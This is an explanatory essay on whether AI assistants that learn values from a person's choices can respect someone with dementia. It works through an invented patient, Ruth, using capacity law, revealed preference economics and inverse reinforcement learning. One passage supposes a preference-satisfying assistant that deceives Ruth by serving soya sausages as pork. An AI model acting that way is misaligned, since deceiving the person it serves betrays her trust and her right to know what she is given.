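# Can AI systems that learn values from choices respect people who lose decision-making capacity?

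## The question and the ideas it needs

Value learning is the branch of AI research that tries to build systems that infer a person's values from evidence, mostly the person's choices, instead of pursuing a goal fixed by a programmer. The approach is appealing because people find it easier to show what they care about than to spell it all out. It assumes that a person's choices carry information about their values. That assumption is less reliable in dementia, delirium, psychosis and coma, when people may choose without understanding the options or may not choose at all. Doctors, lawyers and philosophers have argued for decades about who should decide for such patients, and on what basis. The same questions now arise for an AI system that holds a long record of the patient's own choices.

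Ruth is an invented person who has used one AI assistant for ten years. It orders her food, keeps her diary, and has built up a model of what she cares about. Ruth was a committed vegetarian. When a relative fell gravely ill and could not speak for himself, she refused intensive treatment on his behalf. She now has dementia, asks for meat, and resists her family's proposal that she move to a care home. The assistant has to choose what food to order this week, and eventually a doctor or her daughter will ask it what Ruth would want.

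The question of whether to serve meat to a vegetarian with memory loss arises in real life. The Alzheimer's Society's *Making sure your diet and choices are respected as you get older* describes a man called John who visited his father in hospital and found him eating ham sandwiches. His father had been a vegetarian for over 30 years but had forgotten. *Exploring ethical dilemmas in dementia #DementiaActionWeek* (2024), an article by the campaign group Vegetarian for Life, reports that a Swedish ethics committee considered the case of Oscar, a dedicated vegan with Alzheimer's disease, and favoured serving him meat.

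### What ten years of choices can teach

Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, gave an early argument for wanting an assistant like Ruth's. Goals simple enough to write down leave things out, and a powerful system will sacrifice whatever its goal leaves out. Soares suggested that engineers could perhaps train a system to recognise good outcomes, just as they can train a program to recognise cats from labelled pictures without being able to write a rule for it. Another method, inverse reinforcement learning, starts from what someone did and looks for a reward function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) under which doing it would make sense. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "value learning" in a similar sense, to mean learning explicit specifications of values from human demonstrations.

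The problem lies in "make sense", because methods of this kind assume that the person acts effectively to get what they want, as *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) points out. That assumption was roughly fair for Ruth ten years ago, but nobody knows whether it holds for her now.

A revealed preference is one that economists infer from what a person chose when other options were open to her. Ruth walked past the meat counter for ten years, so her shopping reveals a preference for vegetarian food. If the shop had sold no meat, the same purchases would not have revealed that preference. A stated preference is one she reports in words, such as "I don't eat animals," on a form or in answer to a question. The two usually agree, but only a stated preference can include her reason. Her shopping record would look the same whether she thought killing animals was wrong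 or disliked the texture of meat. The difference matters once she asks for a sausage. If she only disliked the texture, her tastes have changed and nobody needs to mind, but if she objected to the killing, she is about to do something she used to think wrong.

Most alignment research nevertheless works with preferences. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most use preferences as a stand-in for values, which they never define. They trace the main methods of training chatbots on human feedback to revealed preference theory. Their sample grew out of four heavily cited papers and stops in 2024, so it represents the field's mainstream better than its edges. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls this mainstream "preferentist" and lists preference change among the difficulties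 that its proponents admit. Ruth is a hard case of preference change because an observer cannot easily tell whether her preference has changed or whether she no longer grasps the facts it depended on.

### Capacity is capacity for a particular decision

Decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular decision for oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* breaks it into four abilities that nearly all theorists accept: understanding the relevant facts, appreciating that they apply to one's own life, reasoning about the options, and expressing a choice.

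Understanding and appreciation are easy to confuse. Largent, Morain and Karlawish (2026), in *Designing Consent Processes for Research With Older Adults*, distinguish them using the example of a drug trial. A person who understands randomisation may compare it to a coin flip, while a person who appreciates it can say that she herself might get the placebo. In the encyclopedia's example, an elderly woman with gangrenous feet can repeat her surgeons' view that she may die unless they amputate, but then talks about what she will do once her feet have healed.

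Largent and her co-authors advise researchers never to end a sentence with the word "capacity", but to say what the person has or lacks the capacity to do. A diagnosis of dementia does not settle that, and the standard may be higher for riskier decisions. Ruth might lack the capacity to decide about the care home, which requires weighing falls and night-time wandering against the loss of her own kitchen. She might still be able to choose which daughter should decide for her, since naming a decision-maker often requires less capacity.

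Whether she has the capacity to choose her dinner depends on what she is deciding. She can probably decide between chicken and an omelette for tonight. But to decide whether to give up a principle she has lived by, she has to remember the principle, and she may not. The assistant cannot tell from her request which of these decisions she is making.

Decision-making abilities come in degrees, but someone must have the final say, so clinicians give a yes-or-no verdict for each decision. If the verdict is no, someone else gets the final say, but Ruth's present wishes are still relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on capacity holds that carers must at least consider what the patient currently wants, because well-being depends closely on what a person cares about.

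In current practice clinicians also look at how a patient reached a decision and try not to judge the decision itself, because competent adults may have unusual values and may change them. Plenty of people with full capacity give up vegetarianism. An assistant that observes only choices is badly placed here. If it took any break from the ten-year pattern as a sign of incapacity, it would in effect forbid Ruth to change her mind. (Economists have consistency tests, which check whether one stable ranking could lie behind a set of choices, but these do not test understanding either.)

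A clear choice also doesn't show that the other abilities are intact. In *Anxiety Impacts Consent Capacity to Treatment in Alzheimer's Disease*, most participants with the disease could name the treatment they wanted, but they scored less than half of what was necessary on items about understanding the alternatives, understanding benefits and risks, comparing options and working out consequences. A value learner gets its data from the choices a person expresses, and a person can keep the ability to express a choice after losing much of the rest. The assistant could go on receiving clear requests from Ruth with no sign that anything was wrong.

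What a system can do also depends on how a person loses capacity. In dementia the loss is usually gradual, so no single date divides Ruth's capable choices from the later ones. In critical illness capacity fluctuates, which is why *Admission to intensive care* calls for repeated assessment; a choice made on a lucid morning may deserve more weight than one made that evening. Surgical anaesthesia removes capacity for some hours, so if a decision can wait, it is often best to ask the patient afterwards. A patient in a coma has neither capacity nor present wishes, so a conflict like the one over Ruth's requests for meat cannot arise. For people who never had capacity, such as infants and some adults with severe impairments from birth, a system has no capable choices to learn from.

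Real cases mix these kinds. A person with moderate dementia may become more confused among strangers or in an unfamiliar room, so Ruth could show less capacity when assessed on her first day in a care home than she would have in her own kitchen the week before.

### Deciding for someone else

Medical ethics has settled terms for how decisions are made after someone loses capacity. A surrogate is a person who decides for someone without capacity. An advance directive is a set of instructions that someone gives while she has capacity, for use if she loses it. Substituted judgment means deciding as the person would if she had capacity. Best interests means deciding by what would be good for her, with her wishes as one consideration.

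The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes an orthodox order among these. The surrogate follows a directive if there is one, otherwise attempts substituted judgment, and turns to best interests when nobody knows enough about the person's values. Where the person never had capacity, the orthodox view goes straight to best interests, because there is no autonomous decision to reconstruct. (The tests that courts apply vary from country to country.)

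These distinctions cast doubt on one entry in the assistant's record, Ruth's refusal of intensive treatment for her relative. She was acting as his surrogate. If she used substituted judgment well, her refusal is evidence of what he valued and may reveal almost nothing about her own values. If she went by his best interests, it reveals something about her idea of a good end to a life, but she was applying that idea to his life, not her own. Her choice therefore doesn't support an entry such as "Ruth would refuse intensive care."

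### Three meanings of "respecting her preferences"

Someone who asks the assistant to respect Ruth's preferences could mean that it should follow her present choices and order the meat, that it should carry out the wishes she formed while she had capacity, or that it should act on its own estimate of what she would want. *Relating to the end of life through advance care planning* reports that relatives of people with dementia often found it hard to decide whether to keep to the person's established preferences or go with what the person wanted now.

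This example, with made-up numbers, shows how acting on an estimate differs from the other two approaches. Suppose the assistant's model gives a 90 per cent probability that Ruth, with her faculties restored, would refuse the chicken she is now asking for. An assistant that follows her present choices orders the chicken whatever the estimate. An assistant that follows her past instruction never to let her eat meat withholds it whatever the estimate. An assistant that acts on the estimate withholds it because the probability is 90 per cent. A software update then adds data on several thousand other vegetarians who developed dementia, and the probability drops to 40 per cent. The assistant now orders the chicken because of data about other people, although Ruth has decided nothing in the meantime.

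Ruth's own decision can settle the matter only through her present choice or a decision she made earlier. An estimate can't give her decision that role, because it treats her choices as evidence, and more evidence can outweigh any of them. Deferring to her means letting her choice determine what happens even when the estimate favors a different option. The off-switch game, a formal model of when a machine has reason to let a person overrule it, is about deference in this sense.

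Defenders of substituted judgment can argue that the difference matters less than it seems if the estimate is good. On their view, reconstructing the decision a person would have made respects her autonomy, and is the best way to do so once she can no longer decide. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) reviews 16 publications on preference predictors, which are models that estimate the treatment an incapacitated patient would choose. A recurring objection in those publications is that accuracy is not enough, because people form, revise and justify their preferences by reasoning, which a statistical prediction bypasses.

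Some experimental evidence also suggests that people distinguish between being understood by an AI and handing over control to it. Participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) judged AI advisors whose reasons and recommendations did or did not match the participants' measured values. When the researchers proposed giving the same advisors more autonomy, more participants opted out, and a match on both counts did not guarantee that they would agree. These participants could answer for themselves. Ruth can no longer give an informed answer about the assistant's role, but she could have given one earlier. If she had said, while well, "when I can't decide, go with your best guess", then acting on the estimate would carry out her own decision about who decides.

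Ruth said no such thing, and her earlier wishes about food are less definite than they seem. When John's mother, also a vegetarian, heard about the ham sandwiches, she told him, "Please don't ever let me eat meat." Later she developed dementia too, and John could carry out a decision she had made for this situation. When a surrogate carries out an actual earlier decision like this, philosophers call it precedent autonomy. For his father, John had only the 30 years of meals to go on and would have had to guess. Ruth's case is similar to the father's. Each time she chose a vegetarian dinner, she was deciding about that dinner, not about what she should be served if she had dementia and asked for meat. An assistant that refuses her meat because of this pattern may claim to be carrying out her earlier wishes, but much of what it is doing is estimating them.

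The boundary is not perfectly sharp, because even an explicit instruction needs interpreting (does "never" cover chicken stock?), and interpretation draws on the same kind of evidence. Still, what Ruth decided is a different question from what she would decide, and she herself answered only the first.

Present choices also need interpreting. *New VSED Advance Directive*, which concerns instructions to withhold food and drink in late dementia, argues that a person who shows a desire to drink has not revoked the directive, because revoking something requires understanding what it is. By that reasoning, Ruth's request expresses a wish for meat but leaves any earlier instruction formally in place. This does not settle whether the wish or the instruction should prevail.

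### Choosing the target before the technique

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six things a designer could align an AI system with. He was writing about AI users in general. All six would lead to the same response to many everyday requests, but they lead to different decisions about Ruth's dinner.

| Target | What the system does | When Ruth asks for meat |
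|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it to do | Orders meat, unless an older instruction against it still stands |
| Expressed intentions | What she means by the request | Depends whether she means meat, or a supper like the ones she had as a child |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows she prefers | Ten years of shopping point one way, the last month the other |
| Informed or ideal preferences | What she would want if rational and informed | Probably no meat, if being informed includes remembering her reasons |
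| Interests | What is objectively best for her | Whatever nourishes and contents her, which may well be meat |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines it | No meat by her former ethics; her society may not agree |

The medical terms fit this scheme fairly well. Substituted judgment is close to aligning with informed preferences, best interests is close to aligning with interests, and an advance directive is an instruction given early. Medicine also considers time, which Gabriel's definitions leave open. Most users don't need the definitions to specify a time, but for Ruth, both "what she tells it to do" and "what her behaviour shows" must specify one.

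Better inference would not remove the disagreement between the rows. Gabriel argues that AI cannot become ethical just by learning from people's existing choices, because facts about what people do never settle what anyone ought to do, and a designer still has to decide whose behaviour counts as data. In Ruth's case the behaviour is clearly her own, but the designer still has to decide which years of it to count. A programmer who weights recent choices more heavily, a sensible default in a music app, has given the present Ruth priority over the earlier one, quite possibly without noticing. A programmer who freezes the model on the day of her diagnosis has given the earlier Ruth priority. Both have made a moral choice through what looks like a technical setting, and a more accurate algorithm would still carry out that choice.

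Gabriel also gives a reason to doubt that Ruth's past behaviour could ever be enough. Revealed preferences give information only about choices people have faced, and while Ruth was well, she never had to choose between her own house and a care home. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for robust alignment, because they may be misinformed, harmful or adapted to bad circumstances.

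He prefers to align AI with principles, partly because principles let a designer combine the other targets, so that a person can direct the AI within limits that protect her and others. An assistant built that way might let Ruth choose her dinners and leave the decision about the care home to her surrogate. Its designers would still have to state which decisions stay with her as the dementia advances, and whether her earlier wishes, her present ones or the system's estimate should guide the rest.

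## Economic theory: when a choice counts as evidence of welfare

Economists inferred what people want from what they buy long before anyone trained a machine to do so, and their aim was modest at first. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of demand that relied only on revealed preferences and made no claims about what goes on in a shopper's head. The theory requires that her revealed preferences not contradict one another, which anyone can check with her receipts and a list of prices.

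Suppose Ruth spends £10 a week on yoghurts and pies.

| | Yoghurt price | Pie price | What she buys | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | £2 | £1 | 4 yoghurts, 2 pies | £10 | £8 |
| Week 2 | £1 | £2 | 2 yoghurts, 4 pies | £10 | £8 |

In week 1 she could have bought the week 2 basket and had £2 left over, so her purchase reveals a preference for the week 1 basket. In week 2 she chose the other basket, even though the week 1 basket would again have left her with £2. If she prefers more food to less, no stable ranking can explain both purchases. If she had instead bought four yoghurts and three pies in week 2, also for £10, there would be no contradiction, because that basket would have cost £11 in week 1.

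The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) extends the check to any number of purchases. Basket A is revealed preferred to basket B if Ruth bought A when B cost no more, or if a chain of such purchases leads from A to B. In that case, GARP requires that A cost at least as much as B on the day she bought B. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases meets this requirement exactly when there is a ranking of baskets that always places more above less and makes each purchase the best she could afford.

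A pass shows only that such a ranking exists. Suppose Ruth now spends her whole £10 on sausages every week, whatever they cost. She passes, because a ranking by number of sausages fits her choices. She would also pass if she were mistaking them for the soya sausages she used to buy. If her income rises while prices stay the same, she will pass however she spends it, as long as she spends it all. Researchers who give patients consistency tests are measuring whether the patients' choices are consistent, not whether those choices do them any good.

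Ruth's full record would probably fail the test. Say she used to buy the vegetarian supper at £3 when the sausage supper cost £2, and now buys the sausage supper at £3 when the vegetarian one costs £2. Her choices are consistent within her vegetarian years and within the last month, but together they break the axiom. An assistant running the test would learn that something had changed, but not which period's choices to treat as evidence of her welfare.

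### From her choices to her good

Treating Ruth's choices as a guide to her welfare requires a further assumption, and economists disagree about what it should be. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) describes two justifications for using choices this way. Some economists hold that choices matter because they reveal what a person actually wants. Others hold that choices matter because the person made them, regardless of what led to them, which is close to deference.

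In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behavior* (1977), John Harsanyi argued that the final test of what is good for someone is what she herself wants, but that only her "true" preferences count. These are the preferences she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a fit state of mind to choose. Her "manifest" preferences are the ones that explain her actual behaviour, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless thinking or strong emotion. The general approach still has supporters. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* argues that satisfying informed preferences constitutes welfare rather than indicating it.

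On Harsanyi's view, Ruth's request for a sausage is a manifest preference. Neither that request nor her ten years of vegetarian suppers, which might have rested on a mistake about nutrition, determines her welfare. Her welfare depends on what she would want if she were fully informed and thinking clearly, and both are evidence of that.

It is hard to say what would turn the present Ruth into the hypothetical one. Someone could tell Ruth that pigs are intelligent, describe a slaughterhouse, and show her letters in which she explained why she gave up meat. She might understand all of it and still want the sausage. She may have lost the conviction that those facts matter, and a conviction is not a piece of information. The hypothetical Ruth refuses the meat if a designer gives her back her old convictions, but she may well eat it if he gives her only facts and a clear head. Harsanyi's definition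 fits either version, so the designer would have to make a choice that the definition was supposed to settle. The definition also doesn't specify how long an old choice remains a good clue.

The philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman (2011) argues in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare* that satisfying preferences does not constitute well-being, even when the preferences are informed and rational. He defines a preference as a ranking that takes in everything the person thinks relevant, including her duties. Someone may therefore knowingly prefer an option that is worse for her.

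Preferences can still be evidence. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, hold that they reliably indicate what is good for people who are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve them. That has an odd consequence for Ruth. If she avoided meat for the sake of animals, her vegetarian shopping was not about her own interests, and so it is poor evidence of what was good for her. Perhaps living by her principles was good for her too, but the receipts can't show it. Her request for a sausage, on the other hand, is about her own supper, and people with dementia can be decent judges of what they will enjoy eating tonight. As evidence of her welfare the sausage may do better than the ten years. (Her daughter might accept all this and still refuse the meat, on the ground that Ruth cared about more than her own welfare.)

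Ruth's resistance to the care home does concern her own interests, but if she can't take in that she has been falling at night, she is no longer a good judge of them. For cases like this, Hausman advises analysts to try to remove mistakes and distortions from people's preferences, and to try to measure the expected benefit itself instead of the preferences. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) quotes this advice and criticizes it. For Ruth, measuring benefit would mean looking at falls, sleep, company and distress in each place, much as a surrogate does when deciding by best interests.

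Hausman does not say when a preference stops being good evidence of welfare, but treating preferences as evidence suggests that they become weaker evidence when the facts behind them change. Ruth's attachment to her own kitchen was good evidence while she could use the cooker safely. It is weaker evidence now, because the facts that made the kitchen good for her have changed. Preferences may also be unreliable evidence even before circumstances change. Sarch (2015) broadly accepts using preferences as evidence, but argues that defenders of this approach have more work to do to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or are the best evidence there is.

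### Throwing out choices made in error

Bernheim and Rangel try to rely on choices without making claims about what lies behind them. Their criterion ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the lower one when the higher one is available. They prove that no other criterion draws finer distinctions without sometimes overruling a choice. If Ruth ate one sausage at a barbecue in the fourth year of her record, that would be enough to leave meat and vegetarian food unranked. Once the record covers a pair of options, more data can remove the ranking but can't restore it, so an assistant with ten years of choices may get fewer clear answers than one with two. They advise accepting the ambiguity where choices conflict.

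Their main way of reducing it is to exclude choices in which the person misperceived her options because her attention slipped, she failed to recall facts linking the options to their consequences, or she forecast those consequences wrongly. Their example is an American visitor to Britain who looks left and steps in front of traffic coming from the right, which does not show that he wanted to be run over. They would identify such choices using evidence other than the choices themselves, such as a brain scan or simply a test of what the person knows.

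An assistant that has only Ruth's orders has no such evidence, but it could ask her what is in the sausage. If she answers "soya", she has misperceived the option and the choice doesn't count. If she answers that it is pork, from a pig, and smells lovely, the case for excluding the choice is much weaker. Bernheim and Rangel count a person as mistaken when she misunderstands her options, not because of what she chooses given her understanding, and here Ruth understands the option but no longer objects to it. She may have forgotten facts about slaughter that used to move her. But if her daughter reminds her of them and she still wants the sausage, her present choice would stand, even under a rule that seems made for dementia.

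It would more readily exclude Ruth's refusal of the care home. If she insists two days after a fall that she never falls, she is wrong about what staying at home involves.

Bernheim and Rangel consider what to do when most of someone's choices are suspect, as in Alzheimer's disease. They argue that choices are then not enough to judge the person's welfare, and they accept that the judgement has to be paternalistic. They suggest replacing the suspect choices with those of similar people whose decision-making is sound. People could count as similar because they made the same choices in situations where neither was impaired, or because the same things please and distress them. This proposal is close to a preference predictor.

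They add that some conditions, such as a paralysing anxiety attack, change how things feel as well as how a person decides. In these cases, one should work out how a sound decision-maker's choices depend on her feelings, then predict what she would choose if she felt as the patient does, rather than use a healthy person with ordinary feelings as the proxy. If dementia has made meat newly delicious to Ruth, the proxy is a clear-headed vegetarian to whom meat tastes that good. She might still refuse it, since plenty of vegetarians love the smell of bacon and don't eat it.

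If her request does count, it conflicts with her earlier choices, and Bernheim and Rangel say that choices alone cannot settle a conflict between choices made at different times. They imagine someone who chooses one option in advance and the other when the moment arrives. Some would trust the advance choice because the person made it away from temptation, while others would trust the later one because only then could the person properly appreciate the reward. John's mother made such an advance choice about meat, but Ruth never did.

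Bernheim and Rangel argue that a person can't settle the conflict by choosing which of her choices should win, because that would be one more choice made in advance. If Ruth had told the assistant to trust her earlier self, her instruction couldn't show objectively that advance choices deserve more weight. Ranking advance choices above the others takes a judgement from outside the choice data. The law can supply that judgement by giving force to an advance directive, but a value learner can't derive it from Ruth's behaviour.

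Another refinement they discuss would keep coherent patterns of choice and ignore isolated anomalies. In Ruth's first week of asking for meat, this would favour her earlier vegetarian choices. But they admit that any behaviour looks coherent in a narrow enough slice, and they have no general way to tell when a slice is too narrow. After six months of regularly eating sausages, Ruth's recent choices would form a pattern too. Their scheme also has no rule for giving older choices less weight, so an order made with a clear head nine years ago counts as much as one from last spring.

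### Whether there is a preference to recover

Correcting Ruth's choices makes sense if she has underlying preferences for the corrections to uncover. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden doubt that people always do. They criticize "preference purification", which treats inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstructs what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. In their view, economists who do this picture a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, without explaining how that inner agent's psychology works.

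One experiment they discuss shows why they are suspicious. Students who had just received a coffee mug, and could sell it back, valued it at a median of $7.12. Students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Describing the same outcome differently seems a poor reason for the price to double, so something looks irrational. But the experiment doesn't show whether the first figure is too high or the second too low, and there may be no correct figure.

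They illustrate the point with an invented man, Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is more prominently displayed. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited intelligence, information and self-control. SuperReasoner knows how the cake will affect his arteries and how much he will enjoy it. If nothing in his reasoning determines how to weigh one against the other, he makes no error in reasoning when he takes whichever is more prominent, just as Joe does. Removing all of Joe's errors would then not give him a stable preference, so there is no "real" preference for a planner to find.

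A medical example is closer to Ruth's case. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed a method that a physician could use for an unconscious patient who had earlier given inconsistent answers to survey questions about risky treatments. The physician fits a model in which people misjudge probabilities and give extra weight to losses, then removes both distortions and chooses a treatment using the preferences that remain. The method assumes that the patient had consistent values underlying the answers. Infante and colleagues object to that assumption. The calculation yields a treatment choice even if the patient never had consistent values about such risks, and the physician may describe that choice as the patient's own preference.

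Their main examples are people whose minds work normally, so it is unclear how much of this applies to someone with dementia. They accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial, as when a household picks the more expensive of two tariffs for identical electricity. Ruth makes the same sort of mistake if she takes pork for soya. They also discuss a two-year-old who wants more chocolate than her parent allows. They say her wish is not a mistake, because the pleasure is real and the wish makes sense given every reason she can understand. Ruth's wish for a sausage she knows to be pork looks similar. Unlike the child, Ruth once held a principle against eating it, and that may be a reason to refuse her. But if the assistant refuses, it should not claim to be correcting a mistake.

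The objection is stronger for the care home, which Ruth never had to consider while she was well. An assistant might fit a model to her record and report a 70 per cent chance (an invented figure) that a healthy Ruth would have accepted the move. If Ruth had never weighed keeping her kitchen against her safety, and would have weighed them differently on different days, there is no single fact about whether she would have accepted, so the figure can't measure how much the assistant knows about one.

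Hausman defended his position by describing a version of Joe who cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges. He thinks this Joe plainly prefers fruit, and that we can see this without imagining an agent inside him. *'On the Econ within'* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) replies by describing Joe in front of the mirror, regretting the cake, and Joe in the cafeteria, who would have regretted missing it. Both are Joe, and Hausman needs a reason to trust the one at the mirror. In Ruth's case we may not even have regret as evidence, because she may not remember the sausage long enough to regret it.

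Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, tries to save purification by changing what it is meant to recover. The paper distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together, and argues that the structural kind makes sense of purification without an inner agent. This answers the complaint about missing psychology but helps less with Ruth, whose attitudes would fit together if one dropped either the vegetarianism or the sausage.

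*On the possibility of an anti-paternalist behavioural welfare economics* (2021) argues that Bernheim and Rangel's framework, suitably understood, survives Sugden's criticisms. Bernheim (2021), in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics*, defends the field and finds limits in Sugden's alternative, which judges arrangements by the opportunities they give people. Sugden maintains that opportunity comes before welfare in his reply to critics of his 2018 book *The Community of Advantage*. His approach has some appeal for Ruth's dinner, since a carer could put both dishes in front of her, but it offers little for the care home because an opportunity is worth much less to someone who cannot tell what it would involve.

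The defenders have the stronger argument when a factual mistake explains the choice. If Ruth ordered pork because she thought it was soya, no one needs to assume an inner agent to know that she didn't mean to order pork. But the defenders have not shown that correcting her reasoning would reveal an answer when nothing in her life settled the matter.

### A role in place of a preference

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* applies several of these doubts to AI. One assumption it criticizes is that a system is aligned with a person when it satisfies her preferences as fully as possible. This assumption treats her preferences as fixed, complete and independent of context and of other people, and it leaves unclear what alignment means when they change or conflict. The paper also argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, which a ranking of Ruth's suppers leaves out.

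It would confine the learning of reward functions to narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values on a single scale, such as choosing between brands of yoghurt. The healthy Ruth would probably have refused to say how good a sausage had to taste to be worth a pig's life, but a reward function sets that threshold for her.

The paper proposes replacing preferences with norms suited to each AI system's social role. A system built for one job would meet the standards of that job, and a general assistant would aim at the ideal of a good assistant. Everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate the standards. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) extends the idea to health care, where nurses may learn to put patient advocacy first and physicians accurate diagnosis, although both professions accept the same broad ethical principles. A system that helps nurses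 might need different standards from one that helps physicians, even with the same patient.

An assistant designed only to satisfy Ruth's preferences might order soya sausages and let her believe they were pork. She would enjoy her supper, no animal would die, and the meal would fit both her old choices and her new ones. A good human assistant might hesitate to deceive the woman he works for, while some carers would do it and call it kindness. Their disagreement would be about honesty and care, and a better estimate of Ruth's preferences would not settle it.

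The assistant's role may also have to change with the decision. A good assistant to a competent adult mostly does what she asks, even when he thinks she is wrong. An AI assistant can still follow that norm when Ruth chooses between chicken and an omelette, if she is able to make that choice. The norm doesn't fit the decision about the care home well, because it requires someone who can give instructions, and Ruth can't give them for this decision. The closest human role is that of a surrogate, and a designer might reasonably decide that a machine should not take it. The assistant could instead act as a witness, telling her daughter what Ruth had said and done over the years, and when, and leaving the judgement to a person who can be held responsible for it.

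With norms of this kind, the assistant doesn't have to discover a preference that may not exist, but somebody still has to write the norms. Ruth's daughter, her doctor, the care home and the company that sells the assistant all have a stake, and their interests differ. An understaffed home might favour a norm under which the assistant talks residents out of refusing things. Li warns that when alignment depends on participation, groups have to articulate their own values, and the result may depend on whether they have the means to do so. People with advanced dementia have almost no means of doing this. Ruth could have a say in the norms that now govern her assistant only if someone asked her while she was well, perhaps when she set it up.

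## Learning theory: reading values from choices that become unreliable

An economist who thinks Ruth ordered pork by mistake can leave that order out of the analysis, but an engineer building her assistant has to decide in advance, and in numbers, how much each of her orders should count. In inverse reinforcement learning, the engineer does this by making an assumption about how people choose. Learning theorists have worked out what happens when that assumption stops being true, and their results are mostly discouraging for an assistant that can learn only from Ruth's behaviour.

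### From suppers to a reward function

The Bayesian form of the method begins with a list of candidate reward functions and a probability for each. Suppose the engineer lists only two. In one, a vegetarian supper is worth 3 points more to Ruth than a meat supper. In the other, she doesn't mind which she gets. Each has a probability of 50 per cent before any orders come in.

The engineer then needs a model of how Ruth chooses. If she always took the option she valued more, one sausage would rule out the vegetarian candidate for ever, which is harsh on anyone who has ticked the wrong box. The usual model allows for slips and makes them rarer when the options are further apart:

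P(Ruth chooses X over Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(X) − u(Y)) / β))

Here u is the reward that a candidate assigns to an option, and β is the choice noise. When β is close to 0, Ruth almost always takes the option she values more. When β is very large, she chooses almost at random. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this model, called "Boltzmann rationality", as standard.

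After each choice, the program multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance of that choice under that candidate, then rescales the two probabilities so that they add up to 100 per cent. With β = 1, Ruth has a 95 per cent chance of ordering the vegetarian supper under the vegetarian candidate and a 50 per cent chance under the indifferent one. One vegetarian order raises the probability of the vegetarian candidate from 50 to 66 per cent, and five in a row raise it to 96. A single sausage order then lowers it to 70, because that order had a chance of less than 5 per cent under the vegetarian candidate.

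A real system has too many candidate reward functions to list. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes how Ramachandran and Amir handled this with a random walk through the candidates, which can spend more time among the probable ones. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) reports that they also showed that acting on the average of the candidates, weighted by probability, minimises the expected loss. After the sausage, Ruth's average still favours vegetarian food by about 2.1 points, so the assistant keeps ordering it.

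This calculation ignores the dates of her orders, because the program multiplies the probabilities of the separate choices, and a product is the same in any order. Suppose Ruth chose the vegetarian dish at 19 of 20 suppers in a good year and at 4 of 20 last month. The combined total is 23 of 40, which implies a gap of 0.30 points when β = 1. The assistant would conclude that Ruth slightly prefers vegetarian food, which has never been true of her.

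The method also tends to mistake false beliefs for values. If a decision has lasting effects, u(X) has to include all of them, and the standard calculation assumes the person roughly knows what those effects will be. If Ruth refuses the care home because she has forgotten her falls, the program infers that she would accept the falls to keep her kitchen.

Researchers can add beliefs to the model. In an example from *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, Ben takes a can of anchovies off a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can. An observer who knows that Ben hates anchovies has reason to suspect a mistake. Similarly, an assistant could infer that a woman who has been vegetarian for ten years probably thinks the sausage is soya. But that inference relies on her still holding vegetarian values, which is in doubt.

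### When the suppers change

In her good year, Ruth chose the vegetarian option 19 times in 20, which implies a gap of 2.94 points (the natural logarithm of 19) if β = 1. Her rate later falls to 11 in 20 in one version of the story and to 4 in 20 in another.

| Vegetarian choices in 20 | Gap in her values, if β is still 1 | β, if the gap is still 2.94 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 2.94 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.20 | about 14.7 |
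| 4 | −1.39 | no value of β fits |

One explanation for 11 in 20 is that Ruth has almost stopped caring whether she eats meat but chooses as reliably as ever. Another is that she cares as much as she ever did but her choices have become nearly random. Both fit that rate exactly, as does a gap of 1.00 with β = 5, which would mean that she cares less and also chooses less reliably. The formula uses only the gap divided by β, so multiplying both by the same number doesn't change the choices it predicts. Recording another thousand suppers would give a more precise estimate of the ratio but wouldn't help distinguish between these explanations.

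Her other choices might help distinguish a change of values from a rise in β. Suppose Ruth also used to choose tea over coffee 19 times in 20. If β had risen to 14.7 for everything she does, she should now choose tea only 11 times in 20. If she still chooses it 19 times in 20, the change looks specific to meat, and a change of values becomes the better explanation. This works only if the same β applies to both choices, and it may not, because taking tea may be pure habit while refusing meat may depend on remembering why. Like capacity, β probably differs from one decision to the next.

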